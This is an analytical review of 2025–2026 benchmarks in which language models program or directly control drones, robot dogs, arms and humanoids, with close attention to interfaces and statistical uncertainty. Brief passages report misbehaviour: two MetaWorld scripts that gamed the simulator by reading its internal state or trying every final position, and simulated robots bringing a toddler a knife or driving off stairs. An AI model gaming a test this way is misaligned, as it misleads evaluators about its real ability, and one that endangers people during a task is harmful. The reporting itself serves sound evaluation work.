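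Progress was less complete on the flight controller. Earlier models wrote sensible designs but couldn't find settings that worked well, and even Opus 4.6 sometimes produced a drone that responded sluggishly. But Opus 4.6 easily met the standard for full credit on the arrow task. It looked at sample images, checked that the untrained model couldn't already do the task, trained it, fixed a bug and retrained it. Holder ran this task only once per model because it was expensive. He also made it easier than real work by supplying clear arrows and a ready source of training images.

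Holder had solved most of the tasks in an hour or two each, and estimated from METR's trend that the success rate on tasks of that length would be about 80%. Claude's was only 60%. The proposed explanation is that models have seen much less drone control code than website code in training, because most drone control code is in defence companies' private files, while website code is public and plentiful.

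I find it at least as plausible that Holder works faster than the programmers METR times, since Holder does this kind of work for a living and they are new to a project. With METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, the expected success rate is about 86% on a 90-minute task but only about 65% on a six-hour one. If METR's programmers would have needed six hours for what took Holder 90 minutes, most of the shortfall disappears. The rise from 20% to 60% is the more secure finding, since it compares models on the same tasks and doesn't depend on anyone's working speed.

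Opus 4.6 passed every task at least some of the time, and Holder concluded that it lacked coherence over long stretches of work rather than any particular skill. Drone-Bench, by contrast, found that Claude Fable 5, a later and much stronger model, was weak at one particular skill, turning video into a map. Holder's four tasks could not have revealed such a weakness, because none of them required that skill.

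### Models that steer the drone themselves

Andon and Holder both tested models as programmers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, from September 2026, tests them as pilots instead. In its benchmark, DroneCATS, a model chooses a simulated drone's next action from the camera image. It can point to a place to fly to, turn to search, stop to think, or declare that it has arrived. The nine models ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 down to models small enough that they might run on the drone itself. They had to approach a visible target, track a moving one, search for one that was out of view, and command four drones at once.

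The small models flew well, sometimes reaching the target more reliably than the leading ones, but had trouble stopping at the right time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, entered the target zone in 90% of its approaches but succeeded in only 35%, because it declared its arrival too early or not at all. When small models had to command four drones, they tended to give all of them the same coordinate, although each drone had a different view.

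Anyone who splits a job into sub-tasks has to guess in advance where models will fail. If Drone-Bench had tested only flying, Qwen3.5-9B would have scored 90% and looked almost ready for use. The benchmark has no sub-task for recognising that the job is finished, and it may not need one, since following a person has no natural end. For a delivery or an inspection, leaving it out would be a serious omission.

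*MissionBench* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring only complete missions. It tests 22 models on 120 missions in five photorealistic simulated environments. Each mission starts from a single instruction, such as to find the cause of a forest fire, patrol a coast or drop medical supplies in a yard. The model has to work out where to go, how to position the drone and what to report. Larger models did better than small ones, but even the best models succeeded in fewer than 35% of missions.

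Stopping too early was again a typical failure. In other missions the drone reached the target but not the right viewpoint for inspecting it, or it moved back and forth around one spot until time ran out. The back-and-forth movement looks like the trouble with the beach ball, where the error persisted because the corrections were the wrong size.

These low scores are compatible with GPT-6 Astra's success on Drone-Bench. A model can test and correct a program before take-off, but when it flies the drone itself, it has to interpret each new picture as it arrives and can't debug its decisions first. The missions are also far more varied than flights through one office. For now, a general model is probably more useful for writing a drone's software than for flying the drone.

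## Legs, arms and control interfaces: Anthropic's Embody tests

Project Fetch involved no low-level control of the robot dog, as Ilie and colleagues acknowledge. In some tests in Embody, the suite that Berman and colleagues published at Anthropic in July 2026, a model sets the force of every motor. In others, it only steers a robot that can already walk. The results depended as much on the control interface and the robot's body as on the model.

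### Four ways to control a robot

Embody covers 12 models from five companies. Six are successive Claude models (Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Mythos Preview), so it is mainly a study of how one developer's models changed. The others are GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6+.

In simulation, the models controlled three simple machines, a Unitree Go2 (the robot dog from Project Fetch, with 12 joints), a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. They also controlled a real Go2 in some informal runs. Depending on the test, a model used one of four interfaces. A policy here means a neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement.

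| Interface | What the model does | Example with a robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every command itself | Sets the torque of each leg motor |
| Written controller | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | Writes a rule that pushes back when the body tilts |
| Training a policy | Designs the reward, network and training schedule, then runs the result | Rewards a network for staying upright |
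| Supervising a pretrained policy | Gives instructions to a network that already handles the movement | Tells the dog to walk forward and turn left |

Most combinations of model and test had 35 trials. Some tests on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had 50, and the main arm tests had 200. Thirty-five trials are few enough that many of the differences between neighbouring generations on single tasks could easily be due to chance.

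Anthropic was again testing its own models, but it used the same prompts for every company's models and did not tune the prompts for any one of them. It also published several results that are unfavorable to its newest model.

### The latency gap

Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models issued 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per command, so a standing robot would probably fall before the second command arrived.

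Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator whenever a model was choosing its next action. Balancing a robot for two simulated seconds requires about 166 commands, so a model that needs 2.5 seconds per command takes about seven minutes. Because of the pause, scores under direct control measure only whether a model can choose the right command, not whether it can do so in time. No current model could use that ability on a real legged robot.

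The gap matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, which can stop while the model thinks. The study's main text implies that the simulator was paused during the arm tests, but the appendix says it wasn't. Whether it was paused probably made little difference, because nothing else on the simulated kitchen counter was moving.

Later tests measured the cost of not pausing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, ran 54 tasks that involve motion or opponents in two versions, one that waits for the model and one that keeps running. Models could choose their own interface. The three strongest solved:

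| Model | Simulator waits | Simulator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |

All three models did worse when the simulator kept running while they thought than when it waited for them, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. They also switched from mostly commanding the robot directly to mostly writing programs. In a soccer task, models with a graphics processor and a training library trained policies, and only those policies won. A slow model can therefore make up for much of its latency by preparing a fast program or policy in advance, provided it can foresee what the robot will have to react to.

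### What the composite score shows

Embody's composite score rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The score averages results from every body and task except navigation, after converting them to a common scale. It doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completes 39% of tasks, because it combines quantities as different as seconds of balance, hopping speed and success in putting a plate on a stove. It also includes tests in which a pretrained policy performs much of the task. The ranking of the two models is informative, but a different conversion to the common scale could easily change the 3.4-fold ratio between their scores.

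Berman and colleagues conclude that progress has been most consistent on the high-level interfaces, where a pretrained policy handles the movement, and more uneven under direct control. This is broadly true of the period since Opus 4. But in their results for the high-level interfaces, navigation scores hardly changed over three Claude generations, and Mythos Preview was worse than older models at supervising a policy on familiar tasks.

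The tests on simple machines show how much the interface can change the models' ranking. In two of the tasks, the model had to balance a pendulum upright and make a one-legged hopper move. Since both are standard exercises that appear often in training data, Anthropic also invented a third task, TwinFlipper, which no model could have seen. It resembles a pinball table, and the model scores by keeping the ball in the air. Careful bounces work better than hard hits.

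Opus 4.5 and 4.6 beat Opus 4 and 4.1 on almost all of these tests. The exceptions were the hopper, whose results were very noisy, and TwinFlipper under direct control, where every model did badly. Nearly all models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller. To train a policy, a model must design a reward and set up the practice environment, and a mistake in either can ruin the policy. The model must also wait for results before it can correct a mistake. GPT-5.4 was relatively poor at TwinFlipper through the other interfaces, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for it, so its rank would have been far too low if only written controllers had been tested.

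### Standing, balancing and walking

The basic tasks for the dog and the humanoid were to balance from an upright start and to stand up from a collapsed pose. Balancing is hard because every joint affects the others, and a small error grows unless the next command corrects it.

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote controllers that kept the dog balanced for almost two seconds, which Anthropic considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote controllers about as good, but were far behind when they had to command the motors directly. Opus 4.6 could also balance the dog under direct control, but couldn't make it stand up.

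These successes are fragile. When the starting positions included some with the dog on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. Models could also retry after a fall, with the simulator reset each time, and only a few achieved solid balance on their first attempt.

No model stood the humanoid up from a collapsed pose in these low-level tests. If a model fails all 35 trials, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends to about 10%, so the models may be able to do it, but very probably not reliably. Claude models got better at keeping the humanoid upright between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, but the stand-up task alone showed no progress.

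### Navigation and the flat average

In the navigation tests, a pretrained policy handles walking, which removes balance as a cause of failure. The model sets the dog's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and periodically receives a picture from the dog's front camera. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for a simulated human body. The model chooses a short action and a fixed motor system carries it out without balance errors, so a failure points to a bad choice rather than a clumsy movement.

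Embody's 11 navigation tasks include finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, visiting coloured circles in order, and exploring an area and then answering questions about its layout. The composite score for these tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose clearly between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stayed roughly flat through Opus 4.7, and rose again with Mythos Preview. At their best reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 scored 40.4 and Mythos Preview 54.1.

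An average score can stay flat while scores on individual tasks change. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a gain of 24 points on one adds only about two points to the composite, and a loss elsewhere can cancel it. Berman and colleagues report that this happened between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The newer model gained 24 points at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn and 11 points at returning home from memory. On a task where invisible walls block the direct route, the score fell from 15% to 3%. They interpret this as better self-correction but worse replanning around unseen obstacles.

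Whether the changes are real depends on the number of trials. The study lists 100 trials for each model and condition "across the eleven-task suite", which most naturally means about nine per task. It could also mean 100 on each. The standard error of the difference between the two models is very different in the two cases:

| Task | Change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Standard error with 9 trials per model | Standard error with 100 trials per model |
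|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a turn | +24 points | Up to 24 points | Up to 7 points |
| Returning home | +11 points | Up to 24 points | Up to 7 points |
| Invisible walls | −12 points | About 13 points | About 4 points |

These figures treat every trial as a success or a failure. Some tasks give partial credit, which makes the scores less noisy, so the true errors may be smaller. The score of 3% must include either partial credit or more than nine trials, because one success in nine would give 11%.

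With nine trials per task, chance could plausibly explain all three changes, especially since they were selected as some of the largest among 11 tasks. If the same changes appeared over 100 trials per task, the gain on turns and the loss on invisible walls would both be hard to attribute to chance. For the invisible walls, around 40 trials per model would be enough to distinguish a measured drop from 15% to 3% from chance. The comparison also uses each model's best overall reasoning setting, which may differ between the two models. The example shows how an average can hide opposite changes, but it is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 became worse at replanning.

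The jump to Mythos Preview is better supported because it is a difference between whole composite scores, but it depended on the reasoning setting. At its lowest setting, Mythos Preview scored 40.2, no better than Opus 4.6 at its best.

All the models struggled to keep track of where the robot was. In one task they had no camera and had to plan all their commands in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Most did badly without practice, but Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run and the Opus models improved over several. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The models seem to have learned the short route rather than how to plan routes.

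The models failed in similar ways with the real robot dog. Every model that tried to take it one lap round an office corridor failed, often because the model missed a turning or acted as if it had already turned. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, saw the target table reflected in a glass door and ran the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

Poor spatial understanding also makes text-only safety tests less informative. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when answering the written questions, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

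### Touching, grasping and placing

The arm tests use LIBERO, a public benchmark of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model attempted each of 40 tasks from five starting arrangements, for a total of 200 trials. Under direct control, the model chose a movement of the gripper, received a new picture and the gripper's sensor readings, and chose the next movement. It had to locate the objects from the pictures.

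Full success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest, with 11 successes in 200 trials (95% interval of about 3% to 10%). Models made more progress on the intermediate steps. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, although grasps were still fairly rare.

Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed significantly more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and spent more of its movements correcting them. The number of grasps is therefore a poor predictor of success unless the tester also records how many tries the model needed.

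Tests on real arms later found the same problem. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine models commanded a pair of arms on six tasks, with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. Claude Opus 5 closed its gripper on nothing in only 33% of attempts, matching the best models. But it took an average of 6.7 actions to get the gripper into position, so it often ran out of actions before finishing. The rate of such misses fell with each release across three successive OpenAI models, from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

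Leet and colleagues gave partial credit for completed steps and found that the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The best models had reached 45% to 48% by October, so the score can double only once more. Most of that credit was for tasks the models didn't finish. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own, which is another reason for some caution.

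### Later models on the same kind of arm

Embody's 5.5% figure was out of date within three months. In October, *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six models on ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, giving each model 100 attempts at each of three reasoning levels. GPT-6 Astra reached 44% and Gemini 4 Argon 43%.

The interface was somewhat easier to use than Embody's, because a model named a target position for the gripper and ordinary software broke the movement into about 11 small steps. The improvement over Embody therefore can't all be credited to the models. But Claude Opus 5 scored only 6% to 12% through the same interface, so the interface alone doesn't produce high scores.

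Comparing Opus 5 with its successor gives an unusually clear picture of one generation's gains. At high reasoning effort, these were the successes in ten attempts at each task:

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce into the basket | 1 | 8 |
| Cream cheese and butter into the basket | 2 | 9 |
| Soup and cream cheese into the basket | 1 | 8 |
| Turn on the stove and put a pot on it | 1 | 8 |
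| Two pots onto the stove | 1 | 0 |
| Five other tasks, such as closing a mug in a microwave | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All ten tasks | 6 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

Opus 5.5 gained 70 points over Opus 5 on each of four tasks and nothing on the other six. Each task had only ten attempts, but chance can't plausibly explain four gains of that size. No single task's gain was close to the average of 27 points. The average gain also disappears at low reasoning effort, where Opus 5 scored 10% and Opus 5.5 scored 9%.

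Across all six models and reasoning levels, 50% to 58% of attempts at the basket tasks succeeded. Two other tasks required putting two objects in particular places, and none of the 180 attempts at each succeeded. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar split in a different set of 42 simulated two-arm tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts at memory tasks but only 4% of attempts at precision tasks. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts but built a tower in only 2%, and in one attempt it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked. Its average success rate was 22.48%, up from 0.88% for GPT-5.5 with the same interface.

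Part of the difficulty is that an arm doesn't always go where a model sends it. Espinola and colleagues found that movements covered only about 64% to 72% of the requested distance on average. A model will close the gripper in the wrong place if it assumes its command worked, but it can usually recover by checking the new position and sending a second command. The robot dog needed the same closed-loop control for its ball task.

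Better support around the model can raise scores much further than this. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave that model a set of basic motions to choose from and instructive material in its prompt, though no action sequences it could copy. The model succeeded in 786 of 800 attempts (98%) on a version of LIBERO with altered tasks and object positions. Its 44% score came from different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the support exactly. But the difference is large enough that any statement about how well GPT-6 Astra controls an arm is almost meaningless without a description of the interface.

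### Supervising a robot policy

Embody also paired the models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm directly. But on the standard tasks, every pairing did worse on average than MolmoAct alone.

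Mythos Preview did more harm than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it often overrode MolmoAct's proposals when accepting them would have worked. Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks in familiar scenes, on which MolmoAct alone never succeeded. On these, Mythos Preview was the only model that solved a significant share.

A simplified calculation shows how the same habit can cause both results. Suppose a supervisor takes over in a share o of attempts, the VLA succeeds with probability v when left alone, and the supervisor succeeds with probability m when it takes over. Then

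success = (1 − o)·v + o·m

Suppose, for illustration, that v is 80% on familiar tasks and zero on new ones, and that m is 20% on both. A supervisor that takes over in 10% of attempts succeeds 74% of the time on familiar tasks and 2% of the time on new ones. If it takes over in 40% of attempts, those success rates become 56% and 8%. In the real tests, the model decided at every movement, so one bad change could spoil an attempt that was otherwise going well.

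The ideal supervisor would leave the VLA alone when v is greater than m and take over otherwise. That requires recognising when the VLA is about to fail. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted its proposals about equally often on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that they weren't judging the proposals at all. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer on the new tasks because they had noticed that something was wrong, though they could rarely fix it.

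Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks. According to the study, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 also outperformed MolmoAct on them, but MolmoAct scored zero, so a single success was enough to beat it. The evidence that a language model can add something to a VLA comes mainly from Mythos Preview.

The supervised results matter more than the direct ones for assessing what a model could do with a robot, because a company that deploys a robot will normally supply a policy that already works. A model tested without such a policy will look less capable than it would be in use.

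### The compass and the cursor

To find out what was holding the models back, Berman and colleagues gave them extra information about their surroundings.

| Aid | What the model receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compass (dog) | The robot's heading in degrees, as text | Every tested configuration improved |
| Cursor (arm) | A movable mark that reports the object and distance at that point | Every model improved a lot |
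| Third-person camera (dog) | A view from behind and above the robot | −3.6 points for Opus 4.6, +5.8 for Opus 4.7, +10.7 for Mythos Preview |
| Crosshair (dog) | A mark at the centre of the camera picture | Roughly neutral |
| Depth map (both) | A picture coloured by distance | Roughly neutral, slightly harmful to stronger models on the dog |
| Segmentation (arm) | A picture with the objects outlined and labelled | Roughly neutral |

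With the cursor and no change to the model, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten arm tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The 95% intervals, 2% to 16% and 21% to 46%, do not overlap. This small tool raised the log-odds of success by 2.0, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's large gain over its predecessor on very hard mathematics.

The study concludes that models need better orientation more than another view of the scene. The form of the information probably matters too, because language models are much better at using a number in text than at measuring one from a picture. A depth map already contains the distance to the plate, but the model has to find the plate in the picture and convert a colour into a distance. The cursor gives the distance when the model queries it, and the compass gives the heading as a number.

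On a real robot, the cursor's output would have to come from a depth camera and an object detector, which both make mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller. Visual aids can also mislead. When Opus 4.6 steered the real dog with a crosshair on its camera picture, it used the mark to correct its course along a hallway, but then decided that a small bin to the left of the mark was out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

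Newer models are better at reading pictures. When the researchers replaced the camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The older models evidently got more from a description than from the image itself. The third-person camera helped only the two newest Claude models, which fits this trend.

### More thinking and more tries

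Extra reasoning made little difference to most of Embody's results, including those of Claude models commanding the arm. It helped GPT-5.4 in the leg tests and Mythos Preview in navigation. On the simple machines, newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget, perhaps because they made their controllers too elaborate.

This finding has not held up well for later models. In the October arm tests by Espinola and colleagues, raising the reasoning level from low to high improved GPT-6 Astra's score from 28% to 44% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 9% to 33%. Only Opus 5 did worse, falling from 10% to 6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning may help only once a model sees the scene accurately enough to reason from correct information, though neither study tested this explanation.

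On the simple machines, the gains between generations came mostly from retries. Most models' first attempts were about equally good, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead of some later models. Later Claude models improved much more over the following attempts. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already good.

Luck doesn't easily explain this. If each retry were independent, models with equally good first attempts should have about equally good best attempts, unless the newer models' results varied more. More likely, the newer models were learning from their mistakes.

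The models learned mostly from recent events. In one version of the arm test with MolmoAct, they kept only the first ten turns of an attempt and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved, probably because the removed turns had been confusing them.

GPT-6 Astra also depends heavily on retries in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's exact state and restart without limit, but only 30% when it had just the robot's sensors and usually one attempt. Being able to restart helped more than having the exact state.

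Demonstrations are a less certain substitute for practice. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra one example of each task in 340 matched comparisons and found no overall benefit. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports substantial gains from demonstrations on real arms, although the model still knocked over nearby objects and reached the arms' joint limits. *VICTR* (2026), which also tested GPT-6 Astra on robot arms, suggests that a record of the model's own attempts, with feedback on which ones worked, may be more useful than examples from someone else.

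## Household delivery and humanoid control by general language models

The dog and arm tests mostly measured whether a model could move a robot or its gripper to the right place. A robot that works around people also has to notice, for example, that the person expecting a delivery has left their desk. In October 2025, Andon Labs, which later built Drone-Bench, published a test of such skills called Butter-Bench. In this test, a language model controls a small wheeled robot in an office and has to deliver butter to someone.

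### Delivering butter

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind control robots with a language model that plans and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries out the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests the planner alone by using a robot with a tray but no arms, which needs no VLA. The robot's software maps the office, avoids obstacles and plans routes. The language model picks one action at a time, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

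Three people operated the same robot with the same tools, through a web page and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. Andon tested five components of the job separately, and then the whole delivery:

| Test | What the operator has to do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find some packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
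| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the recipient isn't at their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, hand it over and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
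| Average | | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Three other models averaged between 7% and 27%. Each model had five attempts at each of six tests, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% means 12 successes in 30 attempts. The 95% interval for that score is about 25% to 58%, which is far below the human score but includes GPT-5's. The results show that models were behind people in October 2025, but not which model was best.

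The leading models completed 40% of whole deliveries in Butter-Bench although they never passed the Absence test. The whole delivery was easier in some ways than its components, because it had no four-metre limit and a model could pass without noticing that anyone was missing. Claude Fable 5 did the opposite on the drone, passing most sub-tasks but failing the flight. Component scores can predict success on a whole job only if the job has the same requirements.

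Andon first designed Butter-Bench as a single long job with the four-metre limit. Models failed at the driving so consistently that Andon could learn nothing about the later steps, so it split the job up.

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on the Plan test to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls. After enough failed moves, the robot sometimes drifted round the corner and got close enough to finish.

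The Wait test has a different weakness, since even people passed it only 67% of the time. The messaging set-up was probably part of the problem, but it doesn't explain every failure. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived and six seconds later sent the robot back to its charger.

Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that training a model for robotics didn't help, because Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%. This is weak evidence, since the models succeeded in eight and 12 of 30 attempts each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robotics model also responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and may be based on it. If so, Flash would be the right comparison, but Andon did not test it.

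Several weaknesses can combine to cause an accident. Models often failed to tell stairs from ramps. One model tried to warn people about some stairs by driving the robot closer to photograph them, and drove it off the edge.

None of the six models is a successor to another, so these scores show the gap between models and people at one date, but not how it changes over time. The scores are also more than a year old, and later models navigate much better.

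### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

Andon's Blueprint-Bench 2 tests spatial understanding without a robot. According to Epoch AI, a model receives about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments and can carry notes from one to the next, so the score also reflects what it learns from earlier apartments.

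A program converts each plan into a graph, in which the rooms are points and the doors are lines between them, and compares it with the graph of the real apartment. Besides the connections, it compares features such as the number of rooms and doors. The published scale sets a random plan at 0 and a perfect one at 1:

normalised score = (raw score − random score) / (1 − random score)

If random plans had a raw score of 0.30 and a model's plans scored 0.65, the normalised score would be 0.50. People scored about 0.59 on some of the apartments, so a model at 0.50 would be much closer to people than to a perfect plan. Scores below 0 count as 0, which hides any progress among models that do worse than random.

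The comparison ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, although a robot following it would turn left where it should turn right. None of the features that Epoch AI lists measures distance. A drone flew into a wall because its map showed an opening in the wrong place, and that kind of error might hardly lower the score. A good score would show that a model can identify which rooms connect, but not that its map is accurate enough to steer by.

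Blueprint-Bench 2 is well suited to comparing model generations because the apartments stay the same and no human or AI judge is involved in the scoring. Its scores aren't comparable with those from the original Blueprint-Bench, which didn't test models solely as agents.

### Which commands the robot already has

Embody showed how much the control interface affects a model's results. CaP-X, a framework from researchers at Nvidia, UC Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, varies one part of that interface, the commands that human programmers have prepared. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes tests in which 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms.

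With the most convenient commands, a model could tell the robot to grasp an object and lift it, and only had to put such commands in the right order. Without them, the model had to build the same action from smaller steps:

- pick out the object in the camera image;
- work out how far away it is;
- choose where to grip it;
- calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there, which is known as inverse kinematics.

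Success rates dropped sharply, and no model matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. When a model looks competent with the convenient commands, much of its score may therefore come from the work of the people who wrote those commands.

A harness called CaP-Agent0 recovered much of the loss without training a new model. It generates nine candidate programs and combines them, and it saves useful functions from successful programs for later tasks. It also has a separate model describe the scene in words after each step, because feeding camera images directly to the programming model made results worse. Newer models may not need these descriptions, since in Embody they helped only the older Claude models. With only the low-level steps, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of the seven tasks.

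Training can also help. After reinforcement learning, the success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small Chinese programming model, at stacking cubes in simulation rose from 4% to 44%, and the model then succeeded 76% of the time on a real arm. According to The Decoder, the model's programs used prepared commands instead of camera images, so visual differences between the simulation and the real scene mattered little.

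Prepared commands don't always help. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test by the data company Toloka with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts when it chose from predefined motions described in text, but in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it controlled the robot directly from visual input. A list of motions can be too coarse for the task, and choosing from it may prevent a model from using visual input.

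### 85% success without demonstrations

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, January 2026) reported much higher success rates for simulated robot arms. Claude Opus 4.5, running in an ordinary programming harness, wrote a script for the arm, ran it, studied the result and revised the script. VLAs usually learn a task from recorded demonstrations, but this model saw none. It succeeded on 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks, 85.7% of 70 trials on the ManiSkill3 benchmark, and 96% of 50 tasks on the MetaWorld benchmark.

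No model, including Opus 4.5, scored above 5.5% in Embody's direct-control tests on LIBERO. Tsui and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 three advantages. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object, so the model didn't have to locate them in images. Ordinary software moved the gripper to the coordinates in the script. The model could also keep trying until it succeeded or gave up, which took between two and 26 attempts on average, depending on the benchmark and task group.

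A task counted as solved if the model eventually found a script that worked. In a pilot with at most ten attempts per task, the model solved 70.6% of the LIBERO tasks. A success rate of only 11.5% per attempt would give the same result if every task were equally hard and every attempt independent. In fact, the tasks varied in difficulty, and the attempts were not independent because the model learned from its mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that the 70.6% figure is a poor guide to how often a single try would succeed on a real robot.

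The model was given exact positions, so poor vision can't explain its failures. Even with unlimited retries, it never inserted a peg into a hole, which requires sub-centimetre accuracy. Better vision alone would therefore probably not be enough for precise work.

Tsui and colleagues also added written tips, such as keeping the gripper high while moving. The LIBERO score rose to 88.2%, but successes on ManiSkill3 fell from 60 to 57 out of 70 with the same tips. They interpret the drop as evidence that irrelevant advice does harm, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

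An automated reviewer looked for scripts that exploited the simulator, and the researchers counted two apparent successes on MetaWorld as failures. One script had read the simulator's internal state, and the other had tried every possible final position.

### A humanoid with ten tasks

By September 2026, newer models had made it plausible that a general language model could control many kinds of robot without being adapted to each. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares this to the way models already use calculators and web browsers. The model would run in a data centre, and one update could improve every connected robot. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher quoted in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, is more doubtful because GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot. The robot would still need a small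 model of its own in case the connection failed.

In October, Artificial Analysis began testing how well language models control robots with AA-Robotics, which uses physical robot arms in its lab. In November, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a simulated counterpart, AA-Robotics-Sim. The simulated robot is a Unitree G1, the humanoid from Embody, with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

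Each model writes and runs code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. The model therefore doesn't have to work out how to get the robot to its feet, which no model managed in Embody's low-level tests. For each task, the model has five practice episodes in different scenes. It then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one with only a fresh copy of the notes and code it wrote during practice.

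GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra's successes were very unevenly spread:

| Task | GPT-6.2 Astra's successes |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving any packages | 10 of 10 |
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | 10 of 10 |
| Add a number on an abacus | 10 of 10 |
| Fit a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor | 10 of 10 |
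| Play a checkmate on a chessboard; carry a box to a shelf; pour water through a coffee dripper; water every plant | 16 to 21 of 40 in total |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher | 0 to 5 of 10 |
| Put all the laundry in the washing machine | 0 of 10 |

The ranges follow from the total of 61 and the combined results of all nine models, which got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. No model ended an episode with laundry in the machine.

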